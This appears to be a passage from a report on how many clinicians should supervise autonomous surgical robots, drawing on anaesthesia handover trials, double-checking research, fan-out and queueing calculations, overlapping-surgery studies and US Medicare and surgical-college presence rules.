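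The HandiCAP trial, published in 2022, avoided the problem by randomly assigning patients to have a handover or not. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, it enrolled adults with serious existing illness who were scheduled for major surgery lasting at least two hours. Twelve German centres randomised 1,817 patients. In the handover group, the first change of anaesthetist typically came a little over two hours into the anaesthetic.

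Within 30 days, 30% of the handover group had died, returned to hospital or suffered a serious complication, compared with 33% of the group without a handover. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.8 percentage points in favour of handover to 1.9 points against it. None of the hospitals used a standard handover protocol, so such a protocol cannot explain the result.

The trial gives much stronger evidence than the Ontario study on whether relief itself causes harm. It makes a large increase in harm unlikely, at least in hospitals like those that took part. German anaesthesia has two levels of staffing, so in some cases a colleague who already knew the patient may have stayed. Hospitals with thinner staffing might see worse results.

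The trial weakens one objection to rotating supervisors in robotic surgery, but the new supervisor would need information that an anaesthetist does not. The screen may show the planned cut and the tool's position, but not whether anyone has independently confirmed the registration or which earlier warnings were false. With a bone-milling robot, the team can withdraw the tool, exchange this information and repeat a landmark check before restarting.

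An emergency allows no such pause. If a technician watches the robot and calls a surgeon from another room, the surgeon's walk and the technician's explanation both count towards the takeover time. A 30-second walk and a 20-second explanation would be acceptable for a paused knee robot. If a tool were 3 seconds from a vessel, the technician or the robot would have to stop it before the surgeon arrived. If the vessel were already bleeding, someone at the table would have to know how to control the bleeding.

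## Supervision ratios: how many clinicians for how many robots

A supervision ratio is the number of supervising clinicians divided by the number of systems running at once. A hospital might have two people watch one knee robot, so one can notice what the other misses, or have one surgeon watch four robots to save staff. Both arrangements depend on independence, because a second watcher adds most when the two people miss different faults, and a shared surgeon copes best when the robots need help at different times.

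### Does a second watcher help?

Suppose a surgeon and a technician each miss 10% of a robot's faults. If their misses are independent, the technician misses 10% of the faults the surgeon misses, so 1% of all faults get past both.

If half of each person's misses have a shared cause, such as a misleading display, that cause hides 5% of all faults from both people. They both miss about another 0.3% by coincidence, for a total of about 5.3%. The second watcher roughly halves the misses instead of cutting them by nine-tenths, and a third person looking at the same display could not bring the figure below 5%. A bad registration is one such shared cause, because nobody can see it on the robot's screen.

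People may also put in less effort when they know someone else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) asked 36 people, nearly all students, to run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's decisions against the raw data. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that a partner behind a partition was checking the same decisions and that only the team's result would count.

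On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions, and people with a partner each checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest gain, but partners who checked independently and as often as people working alone would have covered about 137.

The automation in that experiment never failed, but *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments with real failures to detect. People with a partner each detected 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Loafing on that scale does the most damage where a single watcher is already good, and there it can cancel the whole benefit of adding a second. If a person alone detects 90% of faults, each partner detects 67.5%, and two independent partners together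 detect 89.4%. If a person alone detects only 60%, the pair detects about 70%.

In the 2018 experiments, when paired participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. Larger groups may need more than feedback. Cymek and colleagues describe a model by Sagan in which each added watcher makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In this model, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but bigger crews eventually do worse. An operating room often holds five or six people, any of whom might assume that someone else is watching the robot.

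Pairs do better when they take turns. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had 60 people search 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who searched one after the other, without seeing each other's marks, found 71%. Two independent inspectors, each finding 40%, would together find about 64%, so there was no sign of loafing. The pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over the whole set compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

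In a second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that were presented as the first inspector's but were scripted. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9). The script included no marks for the last quarter of the images. Pairs still found about six of the nine targets in those images, while people working alone found about three.

Cymek suggests that workload may explain the difference from the earlier studies, in which participants also had other tasks. For a surgical robot, these results support having the second person check the registration separately, before hearing the surgeon's verdict. Having two people watch the same milling tool is closer to the chemical plant, where a partner added little.

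### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain drugs. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, directly observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. According to IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors*, the nurses almost always followed the double-checking rule but rarely checked independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning that the second nurse already knew part of the first nurse's answer. Primed checks were no better than a check by one nurse at reducing errors or their severity, and each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

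Other studies of double-checking are only slightly more encouraging. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. At that rate, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 medicines to prevent one error, which would take about 124 hours if each check took 6.4 minutes. AHRQ PSNet's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, which summarises a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, reports that only one high-quality study found fewer errors with double-checking and none found less harm to patients.

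Checking a drug label is much easier than judging a registration, so these error rates do not carry over to surgery, though the behaviour might. A technician who hears the surgeon say "registration looks good" and is asked to confirm it is making a primed check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, high workload and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip checks, and operating rooms have all of these problems. A second person's signature is therefore poor evidence that anyone looked at the bone again.

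### How many robots can one person manage?

In research on robot teams, fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) defines the two quantities it depends on. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person's last instruction. Interaction time is how long the person then has to spend on that robot.

A robot with neglect time *N* and interaction time *I* repeats a cycle that lasts *N* + *I*, and it occupies the person for *I* of that. During one cycle, the person can therefore serve

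robots per person = (*N* + *I*) / *I* = *N* / *I* + 1

With 20 minutes of neglect and 5 minutes of interaction, each robot needs the person for 5 minutes in every 25, so one person can manage five robots. The 1 in the formula is the robot the person is helping at the time.

If a surgeon must watch the tool whenever it is cutting, the neglect time is zero and the formula gives one robot per surgeon. The bone-milling robots now on the market need this constant watching. One surgeon can supervise several robots only if each is safe while unwatched, and a hospital cannot make them safe in that way by changing its rota.

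Experiments outside surgery have produced a wide range of estimates for fan-out, the number of robots one person can control. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes work by Olsen and Wood in which users directed simulated robots in a search task. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, and Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task. In a simulated rescue mission, *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot that could not plan for itself and 2.30 for one that could. Even with planning, each robot took up more than 40% of the person's time.

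More recent robots need much less attention. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot learning to handle objects needed 42 seconds of human help while running for 1,365 seconds on a test-tube task. At that rate, ten robots would take up about 31% of one operator's time on average, and about 32 would occupy the operator fully. Both figures are extrapolated from a single robot. *Reverse to Advance* also notes that averages do not limit how many robots request help at once or how long they wait.

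Interaction time has to include everything that keeps the person from attending to the next robot. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) models a supervisor on a simulated farm who has to travel to each weeding robot that fails. A surgeon would have to walk to the other operating room, scrub, put on a gown and find out what the robot had been doing. If that took 5 minutes on top of the 5 minutes of help, the fan-out in the example would fall from five robots to three.

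### Waiting for the surgeon

The fan-out formula gives the right number of robots per surgeon only if no two robots need help at the same time. Suppose a surgeon supervises four robots, each of which independently needs help 20% of the time. When one robot requests help, the chance that at least one of the other three patients also needs the surgeon is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

That figure is optimistic because a robot that has to wait still needs help, so the queue grows. Queueing theory can account for this. The table uses the same robots as before, with an average of 20 minutes between requests and 5 minutes of help per request, but lets both times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution.

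| Robots per surgeon | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 minutes |
| 2 | 20% | 1.0 minute |
| 3 | 38% | 2.3 minutes |
| 4 | 55% | 4.0 minutes |
| 5 | 69% | 6.2 minutes |

The formula allowed five robots, but with that many, the surgeon is already busy when more than two-thirds of requests arrive. A half-milled knee can wait six minutes, but a patient losing 100 ml of blood a minute would lose about 600 ml in that time.

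The average wait also doesn't show how often delays are dangerous. With two robots, the average is one minute, but about 13% of requests wait longer than two minutes. If a patient can tolerate a delay of up to two minutes, the hospital needs to know what percentage of requests exceed that limit.

Sharing a surgeon becomes much safer if robots rarely need help. If each of the four robots needs help 1% of the time, only about 3% of requests will come when another robot also needs help. A hospital with 1,000 requests a year would still expect about 30 in which a second patient also needed the surgeon. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those patients need and who else is in the room.

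### Robots that fail together

The 3% figure assumes that problems with each robot occur independently. But robots of the same model run the same software and may depend on the same hospital network and power supply. A faulty update could affect all four on the same morning, and a network failure could cut a remote surgeon off from every patient at once.

Suppose each robot still needs help 1% of the time, but a tenth of this need comes from a shared cause that stops all four together. The chance that a request coincides with another robot's need rises from 3% to about 12%. The share of running time in which all four need help at once rises from one part in 100 million, if faults are independent, to one part in 1,000.

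Records from individual robots would not show the difference, because each robot needs help 1% of the time in both cases. A second surgeon would not be enough if four patients needed help at once. The hospital would need either enough people to reach all of them or robots that can safely wait without a network connection.

Requests can also coincide because of the timetable. In many US hospitals, an anaesthesiologist (a doctor) supervises several nurse anaesthetists or trainees, one of whom stays with each patient. In *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts*, Epstein and Dexter (2012) used a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital to identify when the anaesthesiologist should be present, such as when putting the patient to sleep, waking them up or treating a prolonged fall in blood pressure or oxygen. They then calculated whether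 enough anaesthesiologists would have been free at different supervision ratios.

With one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, 35% of days would have had a supervision gap of at least five minutes. With one for every three rooms, 99% of days would have had such a gap. The calculation tends to understate the gaps, because it assumed that any free anaesthesiologist could cover any room and left out many events that would normally prompt a call.

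Medical emergencies caused few of these gaps. Low oxygen, abnormal blood pressure and similar events accounted for only about 15% of the time when the anaesthesiologist was needed. On nearly every day, demand peaked by 8 a.m., as most rooms started their first operation. Without that peak, gaps at one anaesthesiologist per two rooms fell to 2% of days or fewer. At one per three rooms, they fell to 14% of days, but rose to 62% once staff breaks were counted.

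The study counted gaps in supervision rather than injuries, and a gap often meant only that an operation would start late. Some of Epstein and Dexter's colleagues also thought that an experienced nurse anaesthetist did not need a doctor in the room for every straightforward case. But the study shows that an average can be badly misleading, because several cases can need a clinician at once. If four knee robots start at 7:30, for example, they will probably all be ready for registration at about the same time.

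Staggering start times is an inexpensive way to reduce gaps in supervision. Another way is to add a "floater", an extra anaesthesiologist with no assigned room. In a French simulation that Epstein and Dexter describe, a floater greatly reduced the risk of a gap, and larger groups of operating rooms had fewer gaps than small ones at the same ratio. Six surgeons who share 24 robots should therefore have fewer gaps than six who each cover their own four, provided that every surgeon in the pool can take over any of the operations.

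### Faults that nobody reports

All these calculations assume that the surgeon learns when a robot needs help. If a robot fails silently, the surgeon has to notice the failure, which is harder when watching several screens. A surgeon who looks at four screens in turn, for five seconds each, leaves each screen unwatched for 15 seconds at a time. A tool moving at 2 mm per second travels 30 mm in that time.

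*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) tested 96 people who monitored three displays at once, with automation that was right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to overlook an event that the automation had missed as a false alarm. They detected fewer failures of either kind when their workload was high. They also divided their attention about equally among the displays, although the worst one failed six times as often as the best. A surgeon supervising several robots might likewise fail to give the least reliable one the extra attention it needs.

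Helping one robot also takes attention from other tasks. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) asked 11 students to supervise a simulated robot that collected groceries while they kept a cursor on a moving ball. Whenever participants chose to interrupt the robot, their score on the ball task fell below the 75% target. When the robot requested help, it stopped and waited, so they could finish with the ball first. A surgeon can also finish another task while a robot is paused, but not if that task is treating another patient who is bleeding.

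### Anaesthesiologists who cover several operations

Hospitals already share doctors between patients, and two large studies have examined what happens to those patients. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) analysed 578,815 adults who had major non-cardiac surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. It used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate how many operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering on average. It matched patients on patient, operation and hospital characteristics, and counted those who died within 30 days or had one of six types of major complication.

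| Operations covered, on average | Patients | Died or had a major complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The odds of a bad outcome were 4% higher in the middle group than in the first (95% confidence interval 1% to 8%) and 15% higher in the last (9% to 21%). If wider coverage caused the whole difference, going from the first group to the last would harm about one more patient in every 145. Patients in the first group already shared an anaesthesiologist for at least part of the operation, so these figures do not measure the effect of an anaesthesiologist covering two operations instead of one.

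The steady rise across the groups makes a real effect more plausible, but the study was observational. Anaesthesiologists probably cover more rooms when the hospital is short of staff, and a shortage can harm patients in other ways. Hospital records also linked handovers between anaesthetists to harm, but a later randomised trial found no clear harm. In the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*, co-author Sachin Kheterpal acknowledged that other researchers need to replicate the result.

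AANA, the US association of nurse anaesthetists, cites studies from 2010 and 2016 that found no difference in outcomes between several ways of staffing anaesthesia. The association has a stake in this finding because its members want to work without supervision. The studies compared outcomes by who gave the anaesthetic or by whether the law required supervision. They did not measure how many rooms one doctor covered, so they could be right without contradicting Burns and colleagues.

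Research on intensive care suggests that a ratio found safe in one place may not be safe elsewhere. *Infection Prevention and Control Strategies According to the Type of Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria* summarises studies of how many patients each intensive care doctor looks after. In France, deaths during a shift doubled when a doctor had more than 14 patients instead of fewer than 8. A British study also linked more patients per doctor to more deaths, but studies in Australia, New Zealand and the United States found no link. These countries may differ in how much nurses and junior doctors do when the senior doctor is busy.

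In the anaesthesia studies, too, a trained person stayed with every patient, so one anaesthesiologist covering three operations meant at least four anaesthesia staff for three patients. If one surgeon covered three robots, two of the patients might have nobody beside them who could perform the operation. A ratio of one to three would therefore provide much less cover in robotic surgery than in anaesthesia.

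### Overlapping surgery

Some surgeons run two operations at once. *Double trouble with double-booking* (Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit, 2022) describes how a senior surgeon completes the critical part of one operation while junior surgeons begin the next in another room. The aim is to spare the senior surgeon the wait between patients. The practice is controversial, and professional and payment rules limit it. Massachusetts General Hospital has paid more than $33 million in settlements over its overlapping schedules, without admitting liability.

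Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Overlapping Surgery With Perioperative Outcomes*, studied 66,430 knee and hip replacements, spine operations, brain operations and coronary bypasses at eight centres. In 8,224 of them (12%), the surgeon had another operation running for at least an hour of the procedure, or for all of it if it was shorter than an hour. The table shows the results, adjusted for differences between the patients.

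| | Overlapping | Not overlapping | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.3 points (−0.2 to 0.7) |
| Had a complication | 12.8% | 11.8% | 0.9 points (−0.1 to 1.9) |
| Length of surgery | 204 minutes | 173 minutes | 30 minutes (24 to 37) |
| Died, high-risk patients | 5.8% | 4.7% | 1.2 points (0.1 to 2.2) |
| Had a complication, high-risk patients | 29.2% | 27.0% | 2.3 points (0.3 to 4.3) |

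The overall differences in deaths and complications were not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for deaths includes an increase of 0.7 percentage points, which would be large compared with a death rate of 1.6%. News reports generally described overlapping surgery as safe. *With two major exceptions, overlapping surgeries are safe overall* (Harvard Gazette, 2019) reports that high-risk patients and patients having coronary bypass did worse when their surgeon was also responsible for someone else.

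Surgeons choose which operations to overlap, and if they choose the simpler ones, overlapping will look safer than it is. Statistical adjustment can remove this bias only where the records show what made a case simple. 2 Minute Medicine raises this concern and adds that the study had no data on the experience of the staff who operated while the surgeon was away, or on complications after patients went home.

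OR Manager's *Association of overlapping, nonconcurrent surgery with patient outcomes* (2019) reports on a study at one large academic centre that matched 8,391 patients who had overlapping surgery with similar patients who did not, and followed them after discharge. Within 30 days, the two groups had almost the same rates of readmission (9.9% and 10.2%) and further operations (3.6% and 3.7%). Because the study covered only one centre, its results may reflect how well that centre organises its overlaps.

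A larger sample alone would not settle the question. Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes* that a later study of 87,000 cases did not record what was happening during the overlap, how complex it was or how experienced the staff were. A senior trainee closing a wound would be counted the same as a junior trainee dissecting near a nerve.

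Robotic surgery would have the same problem, because an hour of the surgeon's absence while the robot is idle is very different from an hour's absence while it cuts bone. Overlapping surgery also relies on the surgeon being present for the critical parts, which would normally include cutting. To run two robots at once on this model, a hospital would have to treat the robot's cutting as non-critical, although a mistake during cutting cannot be undone. The results so far suggest that low-risk patients can tolerate a shared surgeon when another surgeon stays with them. They provide little support for leaving a patient with only a robot and someone who cannot operate.

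### Data that would justify a ratio

While every robot still has its own supervisor, a hospital could record when each robot needed help, whether it requested that help, how long the help took and how long the patient could have waited. Before asking any surgeon to cover two patients, the hospital could apply those records to its real operating schedule, much as Epstein and Dexter did, and count how often one surgeon would have reached a patient too late. Because the records keep the actual times, the count would include the morning rush, and the hospital would not have to assume that robots need help independently of one another.

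Shared failures are too rare to appear reliably in such records. The hospital would have to rehearse them, for example by disconnecting the network during a simulated session with several robots and timing how long the team takes to reach every patient. Simulations could also test whether a surgeon watching two robots notices planted faults as often as one watching a single robot. Surgeons in these tests should be busy with one robot when the other fails, because a supervision ratio has to be safe in that situation.

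Comparing complication rates would be a poor first test of a supervision ratio because it needs so many patients. A trial would need roughly 210,000 patients in each arm to reliably detect the difference Burns and colleagues found between their first two groups (5.06% against 5.25%). Even the larger difference, between 5.06% and 5.75%, would require about 17,000 in each arm.

Late responses should be more common than injuries, so a trial could measure them with fewer patients. If a hospital ran 3,000 operations with two robots per surgeon, kept a second surgeon on standby and recorded no late responses, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000 operations. That result would apply only to the steps, staff and software in the trial. A software update that changed how often the robot needed help or failed to request it would require new data.

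## Staffing rules: who must be present and who decides

A hospital cannot decide alone how many operations one surgeon supervises at once, even if it knows exactly how often a shared surgeon would arrive too late. Insurers, licensing authorities, professional colleges and manufacturers all influence where the surgeon has to be during an operation. Most of their rules concern senior doctors who supervise other clinicians, and do not fit well when a clinician supervises a robot.

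### Five degrees of presence

Suppose a robot dissecting around a kidney cuts a small artery, and the patient starts losing 100 ml of blood a minute. The table shows what the surgeon could do from five different places. The times are illustrative, and the blood loss is what would occur if nobody else controlled the bleeding.

| Where the surgeon is | Time before the surgeon can act | Blood lost by then | What the surgeon can do |
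|---|---|---|---|
| At the controls | 10 seconds | About 20 ml | Stop the robot and grip the artery with its instruments |
| In the room | 1 minute | 100 ml | Put on a gown and gloves, then operate by hand |
| Immediately available | 5 minutes | 500 ml | Operate by hand, after walking over and learning what happened |
| On call from home | 30 minutes | 3 litres | Operate by hand, probably too late |
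| Remote, at a distant console | 10 seconds | About 20 ml | Grip the artery with the robot's instruments, but never touch the patient |

An adult has about 5 litres of blood, so a patient who depended on the on-call surgeon would probably die. The remote surgeon can respond as fast as a surgeon at the controls as long as the robot and the connection work, but can only give advice if either fails.

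Who is beside the patient matters as much as where the surgeon is. If an assistant can slow the bleeding to 10 ml a minute, the patient loses 50 ml of blood during a five-minute wait instead of 500 ml.

Official definitions of presence do not require a doctor to be at the operating table. *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from Palmetto GBA, a company that processes claims for the US public insurer Medicare, defines a "physically present" doctor as one in the same room or curtained area as the patient. The doctor need not be wearing gloves or looking at the robot. "Direct supervision" can be further away. A University of Florida policy on teaching doctors defines it as being immediately available in the office suite, but not necessarily in the room.

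"Immediately available" is even vaguer. The American College of Surgeons' *Statements on Principles* (2016) define it as being reachable by pager or other electronic means and able to return immediately to the operating room, and leave each hospital to define it more fully. At the hospital group Nuvance Health, the *Physicians at Teaching Hospitals Supervision and Billing Policy* (2025) requires the surgeon to be in or near the operating suite and able to reach the room "quickly", and lets the facility's medical director decide which locations qualify. Neither document gives a number of minutes. If the medical director approves an office two minutes further away, the patient in the bleeding example would lose another 200 ml of blood before the surgeon arrives.

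### Who can set the rules

If a hospital wanted one surgeon to supervise two knee-surgery robots in neighbouring rooms, several organisations could object, each with a different way of enforcing its objection.

- **Payers** can refuse to pay. This does not make the arrangement illegal, but few hospitals could afford to continue it for long.
- **Licensing authorities** decide who may practise medicine in their territory and can withdraw a doctor's licence.
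- **Professional colleges** publish principles and discipline their members. Surgeons who break the American College of Surgeons' principles put their membership at risk, but the College has no such hold over anyone else.
- **Hospitals** grant privileges, which are permissions to perform particular procedures on their premises. The College wants them to rest on a surgeon's qualifications and a record of performance that peers have reviewed. A hospital could grant a surgeon privileges to supervise one robot and withhold them for two.
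- **Manufacturers** write the instructions for use, which can specify the training and staffing a robot needs. A company that has tested its robot only with one surgeon per patient has good reason to put that in the instructions.

Regulators also affect staffing through the devices they clear. This hospital's plan would be hard to reconcile with the FDA's position that every surgical robot it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. AI law can add duties, such as those the EU's AI Act places on hospitals.

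The hospital controls staffing in more detail than any of the other bodies, because it writes the rota and knows its own building. It also has the clearest financial reason to have one surgeon cover two rooms at once.

### Medicare's rule for teaching surgeons

The closest US rule on presence comes from Medicare, which mainly insures people aged 65 and over. In teaching hospitals, residents (doctors training in a specialty) often do part of an operation. Medicare pays the senior surgeon's fee only if that surgeon was present for the critical parts, which prevents surgeons from charging for operations they left to residents.

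Under 42 CFR 415.172, the teaching physician must be present during all critical portions of an operation and immediately available throughout the rest. FindLaw's copy, current to January 2025, allows the surgeon to be absent while residents open and close the patient. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physician fee schedule payment for services of teaching physicians* (2011) contains the same core requirement, which therefore predates many of the robots now in development.

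The rule applies only when a resident takes part, so it does not govern the surgeon's presence when a surgeon and a robot operate without a trainee. If a resident takes part in a robotic knee operation, the surgeon would have to be there while the robot cuts, after people open the knee by hand and before they close it.

The rule would also count a surgeon dictating notes in a corner as present. That may be acceptable when a resident is operating, because the resident can describe a problem, ask for help and press on a bleeding vessel, whereas a robot with a silent fault does none of these things.

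The same regulation is stricter for procedures through an endoscope, such as colonoscopy. The teaching physician must be present for the entire viewing, not just the critical parts. A similar rule for robots could require a surgeon to be present whenever the robot can move a cutting tool by itself. It would be easier to enforce because the robot's log would record when those periods began and ended.

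### Overlapping operations

Under the College's 2016 principles, it is inappropriate for a surgeon running operations in two neighbouring rooms to be responsible for the critical parts of both at the same time. The operations may overlap if those parts do not coincide and the patients know about the overlap.

Usually, a qualified practitioner closes the first patient's wound while the surgeon starts the next operation. Less often, the surgeon begins critical work in the second room before the critical work in the first is finished. The surgeon must then assign another senior surgeon to be immediately available to the first patient.

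These rules depend on which parts of an operation count as critical. The College defines critical parts as the stages that need "essential technical expertise and surgical judgment" for the best outcome, and it lets the operating surgeon identify them. UTHealth Houston's *Teaching Physician Attestations* says that Medicare also leaves the choice to the surgeon, but does not pay for more than two overlapping operations.

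This definition could weaken as robots improve. If a robot mills bone reliably, a surgeon can argue that milling no longer needs a surgeon's technical expertise and is therefore not critical. Suppose a knee replacement takes 80 minutes: 20 to open the knee, 15 for registration, 15 for milling, 10 to fix the implant and 20 to close. If everything between opening and closing is critical, the surgeon's second operation can start 40 minutes after the first, and both finish within 120 minutes. If milling is not critical, the second can start after 15 minutes, and both finish within 95 minutes.

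| Minutes | First knee | Second knee | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–35 | Registration | Opening | With the first patient |
| 35–50 | Robot mills | Registration | With the second patient |
| 50–60 | Fixing the implant | Robot mills | With the first patient |
| 60–65 | Closing | Robot mills | Free to watch the second robot |
| 65–75 | Closing | Fixing the implant | With the second patient |

On this timetable, the surgeon sees none of the first robot's cutting and at most a third of the second's. The College's principles would still require another senior surgeon to be immediately available to the first patient during the milling, since critical work remains. But that surgeon could be down the corridor, in which case nobody able to perform the operation would be watching the tool.

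A hospital could close this gap if it defined critical steps by whether a mistake can be reversed and how quickly someone would have to respond. Milling would then remain critical no matter how rarely the robot failed.

The College's principles also require a qualified practitioner to stay with the patient when the surgeon leaves. This person must be licensed, trained well enough to do the delegated part without more experienced supervision, and approved by the hospital for the task. A robot has no licence, so it cannot fill this role. Surgeons must also participate actively throughout the critical parts of an operation, but the principles do not specify whether watching a robot counts. A surgeon who checks the depth before each cut has a much better claim to be participating than one who glances at a screen.

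The American College of Surgeons' *Statement of Principles Underlying Surgeon Responsibility Toward the Patient*, revised in June 2026, makes "the surgeon or group of surgeons" responsible for the safe and competent performance of the operation. It allows for several surgeons sharing a patient's care and calls for explicit handoffs between them. This could cover a pool of surgeons supervising several robots, but the statement does not mention robots or give any guidance on which member of the pool must go to which room.

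### One anaesthesiologist, four patients

Medicare's anaesthesia rule contains an actual number. An anaesthesiologist can direct nurse anaesthetists or other qualified staff in up to four operations at once, an arrangement called medical direction. FindLaw's *Conditions for payment* sets out the regulation, 42 CFR 415.110, which has seven conditions for each patient. The anaesthesiologist must:

1. examine the patient beforehand;
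2. prescribe the anaesthetic plan;
3. take part personally in its most demanding stages, including putting the patient to sleep and waking them where these apply;
4. make sure a qualified person does anything the anaesthesiologist does not;
5. monitor progress at frequent intervals;
6. remain physically present and available to diagnose and treat emergencies immediately;
7. provide the care the patient needs afterwards.

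The rule exists to determine payment. An older Medicare manual, reproduced by the American Society of Anesthesiologists, set the doctor's fee for each directed case at 50% of the fee for doing the anaesthetic alone. If the cases are equal in value, an anaesthesiologist earns as much from directing two as from performing one, and twice as much from directing four. The limit of four therefore caps a financial incentive but does not forbid covering a fifth patient. Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from another Medicare contractor, classes involvement in more than four cases as "medical supervision", a separate category.

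Applying the "one to four" ratio to robots would remove the trained person who stays with each patient. The policy of Children's Hospital Los Angeles relies heavily on that person, because it lets an anaesthesiologist who is directing four cases deal with a short emergency elsewhere in the immediate area.

Checking "at frequent intervals" would also be too little for a robot that is cutting, because the tool could injure the patient between checks.

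Some of the conditions would transfer well to robotics. A rule could require the supervising surgeon to examine the patient, approve the plan, personally take part in registration and take on no other work that interferes with these duties. These requirements would limit the number of robots each surgeon supervises more sensibly than a fixed ratio, because a surgeon with two registrations at the same time could not meet them for both patients.

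None of these Medicare rules or College statements limits how many autonomous robots one surgeon may supervise. The nearest figures are Medicare's limits of two overlapping operations and four directed anaesthetics. Neither is a safe default for robots, since both depend on a trained clinician looking after the patient while the senior doctor is elsewhere. The evidence from anaesthesia also doesn't support starting at four, because patients did slightly worse when their doctor covered more operations.

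### Supervision by video

For many Medicare services, including some diagnostic tests and cardiac rehabilitation, a doctor can now be "immediately available" without being in the building. The *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, permanently allows direct supervision of these services by live video from 2026, but not by telephone.

According to the Center for Connected Health Policy (2025), Medicare's change on video supervision excludes services with the billing codes 010 and 090. Code 010 marks minor procedures whose fees include 10 days of aftercare, and 090 marks major procedures whose fees include 90 days. The rule covers staff who work under a doctor's supervision and does not directly regulate a surgeon supervising a robot. Still, it would be odd to accept video supervision of a robot that cuts bone when Medicare does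 not accept it for a nurse assisting with a minor procedure.

CMS also narrowed the use of video in teaching. For 2026, it allows virtual presence across all teaching settings only when the whole visit is virtual, with the patient, resident and teaching doctor each in a different place. The regulation has a broader exception for training sites outside metropolitan areas, where a teaching doctor can attend the key part of a service by video. That exception is in the general rule. The separate paragraph on surgery requires presence for all critical portions and makes no provision for video.

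These policies can change every year. An Endocrine Society summary lists a revised policy on virtual presence for teaching doctors among the 2027 proposals, and CMS finalised the 2027 fee schedule on 4 November 2026. A hospital planning remote supervision would need to check the 2027 text before relying on the 2026 policy.

### Surgery at a distance

Telesurgery, in which the surgeon operates the robot from another site, is the best existing model for remote supervision. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026), an opinion article by a trauma surgeon, gives a prostate operation as the leading recent example. The surgeon was in London and the patient was in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away, and the connection delay was negligible.

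Distance itself adds little delay. Light in an optical fibre takes about 8 milliseconds to travel 1,000 miles, although real cables take longer routes and the equipment adds further delay. A surgeon that far away can therefore grip a bleeding artery through the robot almost as fast as one in the next room. Jacobs asks how such a surgeon would manage a complication, and that depends on the people at the patient's side.

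Japan's health ministry guidelines on online medical care have allowed remote surgery since 2019 on condition that a doctor is with the patient. The Japan Surgical Society's 2022 telesurgery guidelines also expect the local team to be able to continue the operation if the connection fails. The remote surgeon's inability to touch the patient, the weakness in the last row of the bleeding table, matters less when a local surgeon can.

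An autonomous robot would need at least as strong a local team as a remotely controlled one, because its remote supervisor may know less about the state of the operation than a surgeon who has controlled every movement.

Licensing is another obstacle. Jacobs points out that a US surgeon who operates on patients in other states would need a licence for each state. A surgeon supervising robots in four states could therefore answer to four licensing authorities, any of which could object to the arrangement. He also thinks surgery needs common standards like those that made aviation safe, and suggests that the College and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, could lead the work as they did for earlier surgical standards.

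### New roles in the operating room

If surgeons do less of the cutting, hospitals may want other specialists in the room. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) proposes "intraoperative autonomy coordinators" and clinical robotics technicians to monitor the robot's workflow and calibrate its sensors. Integration engineers would make the robots work with each other and with the hospital's computers. Scrub nurses would supervise robots that pass instruments, and circulating nurses would coordinate machines that fetch supplies. The surgeon would choose how much autonomy to allow the robot for each task and intervene when necessary.

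A coordinator could serve as the independent second checker of registration, but could not control a bleeding artery without surgical training. A hospital that replaced an assistant surgeon with a coordinator would be more likely to detect a fault but less able to deal with the consequences.

More specialists could also make it less clear who is in charge. The article warns that AI could dilute the surgeon's authority by spreading information and decisions across the team, and it recommends that the surgeon select or modify each action the AI proposes. This gives a clear chain of command for slow decisions but would not suit an emergency stop.

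The article does not establish whether hospitals should retrain existing staff or hire new ones, and it predicts that training will lag behind the technology. Its proposals are forecasts and are not based on any trial comparing one team with another.

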